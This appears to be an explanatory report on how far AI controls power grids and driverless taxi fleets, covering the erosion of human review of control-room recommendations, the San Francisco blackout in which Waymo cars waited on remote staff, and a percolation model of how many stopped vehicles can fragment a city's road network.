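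China's government has continued to promote AI in the power sector. Dialogue Earth's *China seeks scalable AI models for its power sector* reports that the energy administration called for pilot projects on 25 November 2025 and that selected projects could receive state money. The following April, four government bodies issued the National Development and Reform Commission's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). By June the energy administration was claiming that the industry had introduced dozens of specialised models, according to The Star's *AI integration plan for China energy sector* (2026).

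If that count is right, China has already met the 2027 target for the number of models, though perhaps not the target for "deep" use. The count is little evidence of how much authority the models have, because a model that drafts maintenance orders and a model that dispatches a province would each count as one. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that the power sector's direct investment in digitalisation exceeded 42 billion yuan (about $6 billion) in 2025, and that companies have rapidly integrated digital technologies into dispatching. Those technologies include a lot of ordinary software, so this is weak evidence about AI.

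Better models would not remove some obstacles. Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* cites experts who warn that inflexible electricity markets could limit what AI can do. If contracts or administrative plans fix much of a plant's output in advance, AI has less to decide. China is still the most likely country to be first to give AI direct control of dispatch on a large grid, because the government has asked for this to be explored and owns the main grid companies. This is a guess based on policy documents, and operating records from one provincial control centre would be stronger evidence than all of them.

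### When a recommendation becomes a decision

A tool can officially only make recommendations while the person approving them has less and less influence over the result. One cause is lack of time. Kroposki gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of what eGridGPT should handle, which leaves an operator 3.6 seconds for each. That is too little time to investigate an alarm, so the operator has to rely on the software's choice of which alarms matter and will probably miss any it leaves out.

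In Kroposki's example of SEA-IT at work, the tool prompts the operator with three yes-or-no questions in a row: whether to restart a data link, whether to rerun a power flow calculation, and whether to redispatch the plants under automatic generation control because the frequency is falling. A wrong answer to either of the first two wastes a little time, but a yes to the third changes the output of power plants. The operator gives each answer in the same way, and may well be in the habit of saying yes by the third question.

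The other way is through success, because an operator who checks 200 recommendations and finds them all sound will reasonably check the next one less carefully. Khuhro reports that panellists at a 2026 engineering conference recommended comparing a model's output with classical methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence, to catch events that the model misses. People can catch those events only if they look at the cases that the model did not flag.

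Suppose, as an invented example, that five of 500 nightly requests have a serious problem and the software misses one problem in ten. If reviewers also read every request and independently miss one problem in ten, 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05 problems get past both each night, or one every 20 nights. If they open only the flagged requests, they never see the problems the software missed, so 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 get through each night, or one every two nights, even if the reviewers handle the flagged requests perfectly. The reviewers have final authority in both cases, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from whether they read the requests the software didn't flag.

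Evidence from real control rooms is thin, and the best-documented case is older than modern AI. The US-Canada task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working nearly two hours before the collapse. The operators did not know this and took the absence of alarms as a sign that little was wrong, even as people outside the company phoned to report trouble. The software had no authority to act, but the absence of alarms influenced the operators more than the calls did.

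One failure at one utility does not show how operators generally treat AI recommendations. CIGRE warns of over-reliance and a shrinking role for human judgement, but its warning draws on the World Economic Forum's concerns about financial markets, which suggests that the engineers had little comparable experience from grids. People in laboratory experiments have accepted bad automated advice, but students, or even professionals in a simulator, may behave differently from a certified operator responsible for a real city's power supply.

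If control-room staff accept 199 out of 200 recommendations from an AI tool, the tool may have been right 199 times, or the staff may have stopped checking. To find out which, a grid operator could insert known errors into a training session, or into live recommendations that the system will not carry out, and count how many the staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their displays. No grid operator appears to have published such a test of an AI assistant. Until one does, it is uncertain how much protection comes from giving a person final authority.

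### Batteries, inverters and chargers on one platform

Outside the control room, the level of control is easier to place on the scale. A virtual power plant is a large group of small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, that a company operates together to do the work of a power station. Staff cannot approve every instruction to 100,000 batteries, so they set the rules and software sends the instructions, which makes this direct control. Some of the software is AI, and some is ordinary optimisation that uses a learned forecast. Companies do not always make clear in their marketing which they use.

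These groups are already large enough for grid operators to notice. On 29 July 2025, companies in California discharged more than 100,000 home batteries together in a planned test. The consultancy Brattle calculated that they supplied an average of 535 megawatts over two hours, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Another consultancy, Wood Mackenzie, put the capacity of North American virtual power plants at 37.5 gigawatts in 2025. That figure includes older schemes that pay customers to use less power on request. Many separate companies share the capacity, so no single fault or instruction could move all of it.

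A plan from China's National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration encourages the same development. It describes platforms that take instructions from the grid's dispatchers, work out a strategy and generate control instructions for individual resources. A dispatcher still decides what the group should deliver. Under the same plan, systems in industrial parks would adjust air conditioning and vehicle charging automatically in response to prices and carbon emissions, without a dispatcher's involvement.

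The best-known European estimate of how much capacity would have to act together to endanger a grid is 3 gigawatts of solar generation. It comes from *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe. DNV also found that more than a dozen inverter manufacturers could each control well over that amount. The European Union had about 338 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024, so 3 gigawatts was less than 1 per cent of the total.

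The number is less alarming in the context of grid planning, because continental Europe keeps fast reserves to cover the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A loss of that size would use up the normal safety margin and leave the grid exposed to any further failure, but it should not cause a blackout on its own. Installed capacity also overstates the power at risk. When panels are running at half output, 6 gigawatts of capacity would have to shut down to remove 3 gigawatts of power, and at night a shutdown would remove none. A manufacturer that can send software updates to its inverters does not necessarily control them day to day. SolarPower Europe also had a commercial interest, since the limits it wanted on remote access from outside the EU might favour some of its members over competitors.

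The Iberian collapse, by contrast, began with the loss of only about 2 gigawatts. The problem was voltage, so the place and timing of the losses mattered more than their share of European supply. A single threshold for the whole continent may therefore be too low for a calm day and too high for a strained region. In the simulation by Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, protection contained many sudden swings in demand. But engineers have to set it for the swings that device platforms can produce, which grow as more chargers are sold. Large data centres raise a similar problem because they can also disconnect together.

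Losing contact with a platform should usually do little harm. A battery or inverter can keep running on default settings, as the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating without their remote link. A wrong instruction that reaches every device at once is worse. If about 430,000 chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each started or stopped together, demand would change by 3 gigawatts. Crews could not visit that many homes, so the grid would depend on its reserves and automatic protection while the company found the fault.

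A simple delay helps a great deal. Since 2022, Great Britain has required new home chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes by default before responding to a scheduled change. Spread evenly over 600 seconds, the same 3 gigawatts becomes 5 megawatts per second, which other plants and batteries can follow far more easily. Owners can cancel the delay, and it works only if the charger's own software does. But because the delay runs on the charger, a mistake at the company's central platform does not remove it.

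### Pressures towards direct control

The usual argument for more automation is that grid frequency is starting to change faster when supply is lost. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries connect through electronics and do not normally supply the inertia that heavy spinning generators do. In the earlier example of a network that loses a tenth of its output, the frequency fell to 49 hertz in two seconds. If the inertia constant falls from 5 seconds to 2, the frequency drops at (50 ÷ 4) × 0.1, or 1.25 hertz per second, and reaches 49 hertz in 0.8 seconds.

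This is a good reason to use automatic control, but a weak reason to put AI in charge. People could not respond even within two seconds, so cutting the time to 0.8 seconds doesn't change what they can do. A battery can respond in a fraction of a second by following a one-line rule to raise its output as the frequency falls, and engineers can test that rule thoroughly. The case for AI is stronger in the next few minutes, when several things have gone wrong and someone has to find a combination of actions that no written procedure covers. This happened during PJM's windstorm.

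Kroposki wants automation "especially in emergency condition", when operators need the most help. But Choi, at the same laboratory, lists extreme cases missing from the AI's training among the main obstacles to using it. Both are right, so emergencies are a bad place to start giving AI direct control. Kroposki's example of an emergency is the Texas freeze of February 2021, when winter demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts in the extreme planning case. A simulator can produce artificial emergencies for training, but only of the kinds that somebody thought to simulate.

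Workload may increase reliance on AI more than the need for speed does. According to Khuhro, operators have more data and more scenarios to consider, and often less experience than their predecessors had. A control centre that adopts an AI assistant to handle the workload may later be unable to manage without it. CAISO could still return to manual work for its nightly review, which would take about 40 hours of work a day and would mostly delay maintenance. But if the number of requests tripled and the staff stayed the same, CAISO could no longer make that switch on short notice.

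### What holds it back

In North America, reliability rules slow the shift to AI control. NERC requires real-time operators of the bulk grid to be certified, and Choi asks whether an AI could meet such a requirement. For now, a company could let software do most of the work but would still need certified operators on shift. This keeps people in the control room but does not ensure that they practise working without the software.

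NERC's security standards also restrict where the software can run. Kroposki says they currently don't allow cloud services, while ERCOT thinks some of their definitions may need revising before critical systems can use the cloud. According to Khuhro, the Pacific Northwest laboratory has pointed to demonstrated ways of building compliant cloud applications. Whichever reading is right, this restriction doesn't limit the software's authority. A model on the utility's own computers could comply and still have direct control, and good models that fit on such computers are becoming easier to get.

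Liability probably favours keeping a person in the process, at least on paper. A US utility that breaks a reliability standard can face a penalty of more than $1 million a day for each violation, and it cannot easily pass the blame to a software supplier. Managers may therefore want a named operator to approve each action. But if an employer is more likely to blame operators for a power cut when they overrule the software than when they follow a bad recommendation, they will tend to approve its recommendations automatically.

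The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with their partners in December 2025 is the clearest official statement against direct control by AI. Some of its technical advice is stronger than the general call for a human in the loop. The agencies prefer designs in which the control system sends data out to the AI and gives it no standing access back in. An AI connected this way has no path to a switch, so it cannot operate one, whatever its instructions or aims. The agencies also want operators to set performance limits below which a process returns to a non-AI system, and to write down in advance how to bypass or replace the AI.

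Two features weaken the guidance: it is voluntary, and in many cases it accepts conventional automation as the fallback. That fallback is sensible when a single model is faulty, but it does not keep anyone able to run the system by hand. The agencies also note that current AI standards mostly concern office computing, so a utility that wants to follow the guidance has no established test to show that its system is safe enough for a control room.

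The agencies also describe a less visible way for AI to gain direct control. Some industrial controllers already run small trained models on the device, for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state, and manufacturers are adding more. A utility that replaces an old controller with the current version may give AI direct control of some equipment without its dispatchers discussing it. The agencies advise buyers to make suppliers disclose such features and to secure the right to turn them off.

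By the early 2030s, narrower uses of AI seem more likely than a system that dispatches a whole Western grid without approval. Trained models could run inside equipment, platforms could control devices in homes, and AI could take actions in the control room unless an operator objects. Any of these could come sooner if models keep improving at their recent pace, and a serious accident could delay them all. The contract terms that CISA and its partners recommend would at least let a utility find out how much of this AI it has already bought.

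## Driverless fleets and the remote staff behind them

AI directly controls driverless taxis, while Western grid operators mostly do not give it direct control of their systems. Taxi companies have also removed the human driver who could take over. The remote staff who replace the driver can handle everyday problems, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 overwhelmed them in a single evening.

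### From one driver per car to a shared pool

When a driverless car can't handle a situation, it stops and waits for remote assistance staff or, failing that, a recovery crew. The whole fleet shares these staff and crews, so there are enough of them only while few cars need help at the same time. If 800 ordinary taxis reach dead traffic lights, none has to wait for help because each has its own driver.

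Gerardo Interiano of Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, told a US senator that if no remote worker answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). That is a sound fallback for one truck beside an empty shoulder. But on a jammed city street, a car may have nowhere to pull over, and if it stops in its lane it blocks everyone behind it.

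Remote staff have different powers at different companies. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, lets them mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown*. The car's software can reject the suggestion. Some of Waymo's American staff can also move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, though Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that they had never done this outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

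The Tesla figure comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, who questioned seven companies. The report emphasizes the delay on the data link, which at Waymo averages 150 milliseconds one way for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. That delay would matter to someone steering a moving car, but for a car waiting at a junction it is far shorter than the wait for an available member of staff.

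Bad advice from remote workers is a more serious worry. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous suggestions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

All seven also refused to say how often staff intervene. Waymo (2026) did say in a blog post that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles. The whole remote workforce must be several times larger to cover every shift, though some news reports treated the 70 as the total. Aurora gave Markey no ratio, and May Mobility said only that it employed "a relatively small number" of remote staff.

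Waymo wouldn't disclose how much its remote staff help the cars, but its other figures imply an upper limit. With 70 people on duty around the clock, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet gives over 400,000 rides. Even if they never paused, they could spend at most 106 seconds on the average ride, which covers about ten miles. The software therefore does nearly all the driving, but there are far too few staff to take over if a large part of the fleet needs help at once.

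### Cars that nobody on the street can drive

Waymo converted Jaguars that were built for human drivers, and the cars still have steering wheels and other manual controls, so a recovery worker, or a firefighter if necessary, can get in and drive one away. The hand-operated switches in Ukraine's substations provide a similar manual backup.

Newer robotaxi designs leave out manual driving controls. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs robotaxis with no steering wheel, and Tesla unveiled its Cybercab without a wheel or pedals. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) reports that a button in a Zoox connects passengers to support staff and that the Cybercab has a stop button. These buttons help when a car is driving badly, but not when it has already stopped in front of a fire engine. Someone would then have to reach the company and get it to move the car, or find equipment to drag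 or lift it.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked Waymo about the risks of such vehicles. Waymo (2026) replied in writing that they bring "unique and difficult-to-identify risks" but opposed general rules, preferring to deal with each design separately. That makes sense for doors and seat belts, but for emergencies a regulator could ask of every design whether a person standing beside the vehicle can move it when the company does not answer the phone.

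### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of its customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

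By Waymo's account, they also worked for several hours in this outage. The company said in its filing that it detected the first dark signals at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble at first. At about three it began recalling some cars because its own depots had lost power. At about five, confirmation requests surged and answers slowed, so some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Mission Local (2025) received the company's announcement a little after seven.

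Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that trouble with the robotaxis began "almost immediately", just as the city went dark. Her account differs from Waymo's, but the sun set shortly before five that day, so both may be describing the same moment. According to The Voice of San Francisco, her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

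SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists the harm that city departments reported. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car in person. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks handled nearly all of these cases, but emergency workers moved two of the cars.

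Most of Waymo's fleet kept going, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Some pictures that spread online showed cars properly parked at the kerb, waiting their turn to return to a depot. Buses and trains also had problems. But Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" more than a fault in the cars' software, according to the AP report, which Fortune carried.

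Several accounts overstate the number of stalled cars. SFCTA writes of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also gives more than 1,500. Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but only 829 of its cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm. The figure therefore counts stops, which averaged nearly two per car. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a long wait behind other traffic could also count.

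The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, which fits the 63 retrievals. The number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once. Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret.

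### How the backlog grows

A fleet that is coping at four o'clock might be in trouble by six if requests for remote help increase. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 remote staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 140 a minute. Hardly any car waits while requests come in more slowly than that. If 200 come in each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait about four more minutes.

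A real backlog would level off sooner, because the fleet is finite and a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. Suppose the fleet has 829 cars and sends 200 requests a minute when all of them are moving. With W cars stopped, the rate is

requests per minute = 200 × (829 − W) ÷ 829

The backlog stops growing when this falls to 140, which happens when W is about 249. At any moment, 30 per cent of the fleet is then stationary, and the average stop lasts 249 ÷ 140, or 1.8 minutes. A city could probably tolerate that nuisance.

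If the company triples the fleet to 2,487 cars without hiring anyone, the cars send 600 requests a minute when all are moving. The backlog levels off at 1,907 stopped cars, which is 77 per cent of the fleet and more than seven times as many as before the expansion. The average stop lasts nearly 14 minutes. The size of the fleet still limits the backlog, but that limit offers little protection if the company adds cars faster than staff.

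The example is too optimistic in two ways. It assigns all 70 staff to San Francisco, although Waymo's remote staff also serve its other cities. It also assumes that an answer always gets a car moving. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Someone might have to free them in the right order, which is hard when remote staff deal with each car separately. If a car gets permission to cross a junction but the junction is then full, it may have to send another request.

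Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the company studies demand for assistance and can increase the supply to match, but it clearly didn't do so fast enough on 20 December. Waymo says it has since improved its staffing for large incidents, but it didn't tell the hearing how many staff it had added.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The blackout didn't break Waymo's cars or its remote assistance. Three months later, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, and the problem seems to have started inside the operator's own systems. All the cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The police began to receive reports of stopped cars just before nine in the evening.

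*Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) describes passengers stuck for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. One woman on an overpass couldn't reach customer service at first. She was then told repeatedly that a specialist was on the way, but her rescue request was eventually cancelled. There were some light collisions but no reported injuries.

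The preliminary explanation was a "system failure", without further detail. Spooky, who writes for a website of curiosities, suggests that a fault in the central fleet-management system could have affected all the cars at once. This is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, extra remote staff could have calmed the passengers but not got the cars moving, because the fault would have been in the system that connects staff to cars. Only crews on the street could have cleared the roads, and a robotaxi company has far fewer crews than cars.

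### Floods, freeways and police officers

The following November, a storm brought San Francisco its wettest 18 November since 1918. At least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets, according to the mayor, and the company suspended service in the Bay Area at about eleven in the morning. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars in service, a spokesman said in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

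Half an hour is sixty times the 30 seconds in the queue example. If even a few requests in an emergency take that long, the pool clears far fewer than the simple calculation suggests.

Five cars got stuck, far fewer than in the blackout, probably partly because Waymo withdrew cars early. Waymo went further on 23 November, suspending service at 4 a.m. ahead of more storms to keep the streets clear for emergency crews, according to *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). This is similar to holding aircraft on the ground. It is cheap and it works if someone sees the trouble coming, which is why Koopman keeps asking about earthquakes, which come without warning.

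On freeways, Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake and kept driving when they should have stopped. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped its freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

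Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) puts each recall at 4,488 vehicles and describes the crash behind the second one. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle.

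Waymo finished updating the software for this in early November, and one crash is not much evidence. But when traffic lights fail, cities rely on officers to direct cars by hand, as San Francisco's police did on the night of the blackout. This fallback depends on every driver following the officer's signals, so a fleet that follows them poorly weakens it as well as the fleet's own fallback.

### Rules for emergencies

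San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis itself, because California leaves that to state agencies. From 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires companies to run a phone line that connects emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait was 106 times that limit. The law also lets emergency services send driverless vehicles a notice to avoid an area. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to feeding the fire department's existing notices directly into its software.

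California will introduce fines in 2028 for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). The fines give companies a reason to hire more remote staff, but neither the fines nor the phone rule sets a minimum number. Even a prompt answer may not be enough, since a deputy fire chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

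Other proposals deal with staffing more directly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want to require further permits for companies whose fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the queue example, fleet size is the right trigger for intervention because trouble grows much faster than the fleet. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and he is working on a bill.

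Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules should address. By then, the company believed it had fixed the immediate problem. But without a rule, the public has only Waymo's word that the fix works. For competitors that haven't yet had a blackout, the public likewise has only each company's word that its cars could handle one.

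### Whether the fixes are enough

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its cars there can treat dark signals as four-way stops. Jain says in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that it can act sooner.

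In its wider defence, the company claims 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse in San Francisco than human drivers would have had. Engadget reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found roughly 65 per cent fewer crashes in 2025. Critics sometimes cite raw totals, which don't account for how many cars each company runs. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes reported in the state in 2026. That share mostly reflects how few driverless cars other companies run there.

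The crash record is a good reason to keep robotaxis on the road, but it isn't evidence about emergencies. Almost all of it comes from ordinary days, and it doesn't include harms such as a patient waiting 40 minutes longer for an ambulance.

The fix for dark signals may well remove most of the dependence on remote staff, because cars that no longer request checks don't create a queue. Someone at Waymo still has to notice the blackout and mark the area, and the message has to reach the cars, but that is one decision instead of thousands. The fix also means accepting a little more risk at each junction, since the company had introduced the checks for safety, and the freeway incidents are a reason to doubt that a more decisive car is always better.

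For anything else that confuses many cars at once, the fixes only raise the load at which cars start waiting for remote staff. In the queue example, halving the number of requests per car eliminates the backlog for a fleet of 829. If the fleet grows to 2,487 cars with the same 70 staff, the backlog returns and 1,326 cars stand still. Growth can use up that margin within a few years. Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 vehicles to nearly 4,500 between February and November 2026.

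Waymo may have got the blackout fix right the first time, but that would be an exception given its record with earlier fixes. It changed its software after cars entered construction zones in the spring, but cars entered them again in November. It updated the software after a car drove into a flooded street in San Antonio, but another car later did the same in Atlanta. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the school-bus violations under federal review came after the company said it had deployed its remedy.

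A drill could provide better evidence than either side has now. Waymo could stop answering requests from the empty cars in one district for an hour late one night, with recovery crews standing by. It could then publish how many cars stopped, where, and how long the crews took to clear them. A regulator could require every company to do this before adding another thousand cars.

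## How many stopped vehicles block a city

The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan blocked streets without bringing either city to a standstill. A model from 2019 gives a rough idea of how many vehicles would have to stop at once to do that. It works equally well for an attack, an outage or a faulty update, because it depends only on how many vehicles are left standing in the road. The number is far higher than any robotaxi company now runs in one city, but ordinary cars with an internet connection are already numerous enough.

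### How stopped cars close a road

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) first simulated a three-lane road on which drivers kept their distance and changed lanes much as real drivers do. They then halted a random selection of the cars. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the runs, and in the rest it moved slowly, at about 400 vehicles per hour in each lane. The runs ranged from halting no cars to halting all of them, so the 85 per cent isn't an estimate of how likely a standstill is.

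The outcome depended on the number of stopped vehicles per kilometre, and hardly at all on the amount of other traffic. This suggested percolation, the physicists' term for scattered obstacles joining into an unbroken barrier. A road closes when stopped vehicles happen to line up across all its lanes. The barrier exists as soon as the vehicles stop, whereas an ordinary traffic jam grows as more cars arrive.

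For a road of length L with l lanes and d stopped vehicles per kilometre in each lane, the chance that the road is closed is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(l−1) × (2 − s/L)^(l−1)]^((L × d)^l)

where s is 14 metres, or twice the 7 metres of road that a car takes up in dense traffic. If two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes have their centres less than 14 metres apart along the road, a third car can't fit through between them.

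On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped vehicles in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs with one vehicle in each lane. If every vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere along the road, the chance that a given pair is close enough together to block it is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8 per cent. The chance that no pair blocks the road is 0.972^36, or 36 per cent, so the chance that the road is blocked is 64 per cent.

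A third lane makes it much less likely that the road is blocked. It now takes three stopped vehicles, one in each lane, with the middle one close to both of the others. The chance of that for any given three is 2.8 per cent squared, or about 0.08 per cent. With 216 possible sets of three, the chance that at least one closes the road is only 15 per cent.

The pairs aren't strictly independent, because each vehicle belongs to several of them, but the formula still matched the simulations almost perfectly. It also shows that the risk falls quickly when fewer vehicles stop. With three per kilometre in each lane instead of six, the chance drops from 64 to 22 per cent on two lanes and from 15 to 2 per cent on three.

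### Manhattan in pieces

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They randomly marked each street as open or closed, according to its calculated chance of closing, and checked which junctions drivers could still travel between.

Up to about 10 stopped vehicles per kilometre per lane, only small pockets were cut off from the main network. At about 13, the critical density, the city fragmented, meaning that the largest connected piece was no longer much bigger than the second largest. Many streets were still open at that point, because a two-lane block 100 metres long had only a 40 per cent chance of closing. By 20, almost every road was closed.

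Access to hospitals followed the same pattern. At densities below 10, drivers at nearly every junction could still reach a hospital, but access fell steeply once the city fragmented. At densities of 30 or more, drivers could reach a hospital only if there was one at their own junction.

With fewer than about 2,500 stopped vehicles in Manhattan, more than 95 per cent of road links stayed open on average. But closures could cluster by chance. In one simulation run, 2,500 stopped vehicles closed over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

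"Access" here also means only that some route exists, however long or crowded. The ambulance delay in San Francisco happened when the city was nowhere near fragmentation. In traffic simulations, the researchers found serious slowing well below the critical density, and they put the usual onset of disruptive jams at about 5 stopped vehicles per kilometre per lane. The figure of 13 is better read as the point where emergency services would have to clear roads before they could do anything else.

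### Where the model may be wrong

The formula counts every one-lane street as closed as soon as the density of stopped vehicles is above zero. But at one stopped vehicle per kilometre, fewer than a tenth of 100-metre streets would contain one, so the formula exaggerates the damage in cities with many narrow streets when few vehicles have stopped. The exaggeration is smaller near the critical density, where roughly three-quarters of 100-metre streets would contain a stopped vehicle.

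Random placement is a reasonable assumption on a freeway. Vivek and colleagues checked this assumption against recordings of real American drivers, and the formula again fitted closely. City traffic is less random. Red lights line cars up side by side, the arrangement that closes a road, and robotaxis gather where their customers are. Both make blockages more likely in the busiest districts than the citywide density would imply. But a robotaxi in trouble is supposed to pull over if it can. If half of the stopped cars reach the kerb, the density in the example falls from six to three.

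Manhattan also has an unusually dense grid with many parallel streets, so a driver who finds one closed can try the next. A city that depends on a few bridges, or a suburb where each estate has a single way out, could split into disconnected areas at a lower density of stopped vehicles.

Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, used mobile phone records of morning rush-hour trips in Boston and found that almost 80 per cent of the quickest routes passed through 5 per cent of the junctions. Cars stopped at random would mostly miss those junctions, so the same number of vehicles can do much more harm if they happen to stop there.

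The Boston study also modelled how a blockage spreads over time. In a small simulated grid of 80 roads, closing one road affected about 6 per cent of routes at first, but the queue behind it spilled into neighbouring roads until the whole grid was full. Vivek estimated that half of Boston would fill with stationary vehicles in two to four hours.

That is probably too fast, because vehicles keep entering the simulated grid at the same rate and those whose route is blocked join the jam. Real drivers turn round, take another street or stay at home once they hear the news, and police can close the approaches. The Manhattan model has the opposite fault, since it covers only the moment when the vehicles stop and leaves out the queues that form afterwards. A real city presumably falls somewhere between the two, but nobody has the data to say where. No event so far has come close to the critical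 density. Vivek and colleagues report at most about 30 simultaneous accidents in New York's records.

Neither model includes anyone moving the stopped vehicles, which may be the most important omission. A barrier needs a vehicle in every lane, so moving one of them can reopen the road. In the two-lane example, the 12 stopped vehicles form only one blocking pair on average, and towing one car from that pair reopens a kilometre of road. At 13 stopped vehicles per kilometre per lane, 26 vehicles form between four and five blocking pairs on average. Reopening the road then takes more towing, but still much less than clearing all 26.

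Suppose a city's crews can remove 100 vehicles an hour. They would need 25 hours to clear 2,500 vehicles, but a few hours might be enough to open one lane on the main routes to the hospitals. People in the cars could speed up the work. A stalled car with a driver can often roll to the kerb with a push if its wheels can turn freely, but an empty robotaxi without a steering wheel is harder to move.

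### Robotaxi fleets now and in 2035

Robotaxi fleets are far below these thresholds. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and just under 4,500 by the time of its November recalls, across 15 American cities. According to a Bloomberg breakdown cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), San Francisco has more than 1,200 cars in a service area of over 860 square kilometres, and Los Angeles has more than 900 in over 310 square kilometres.

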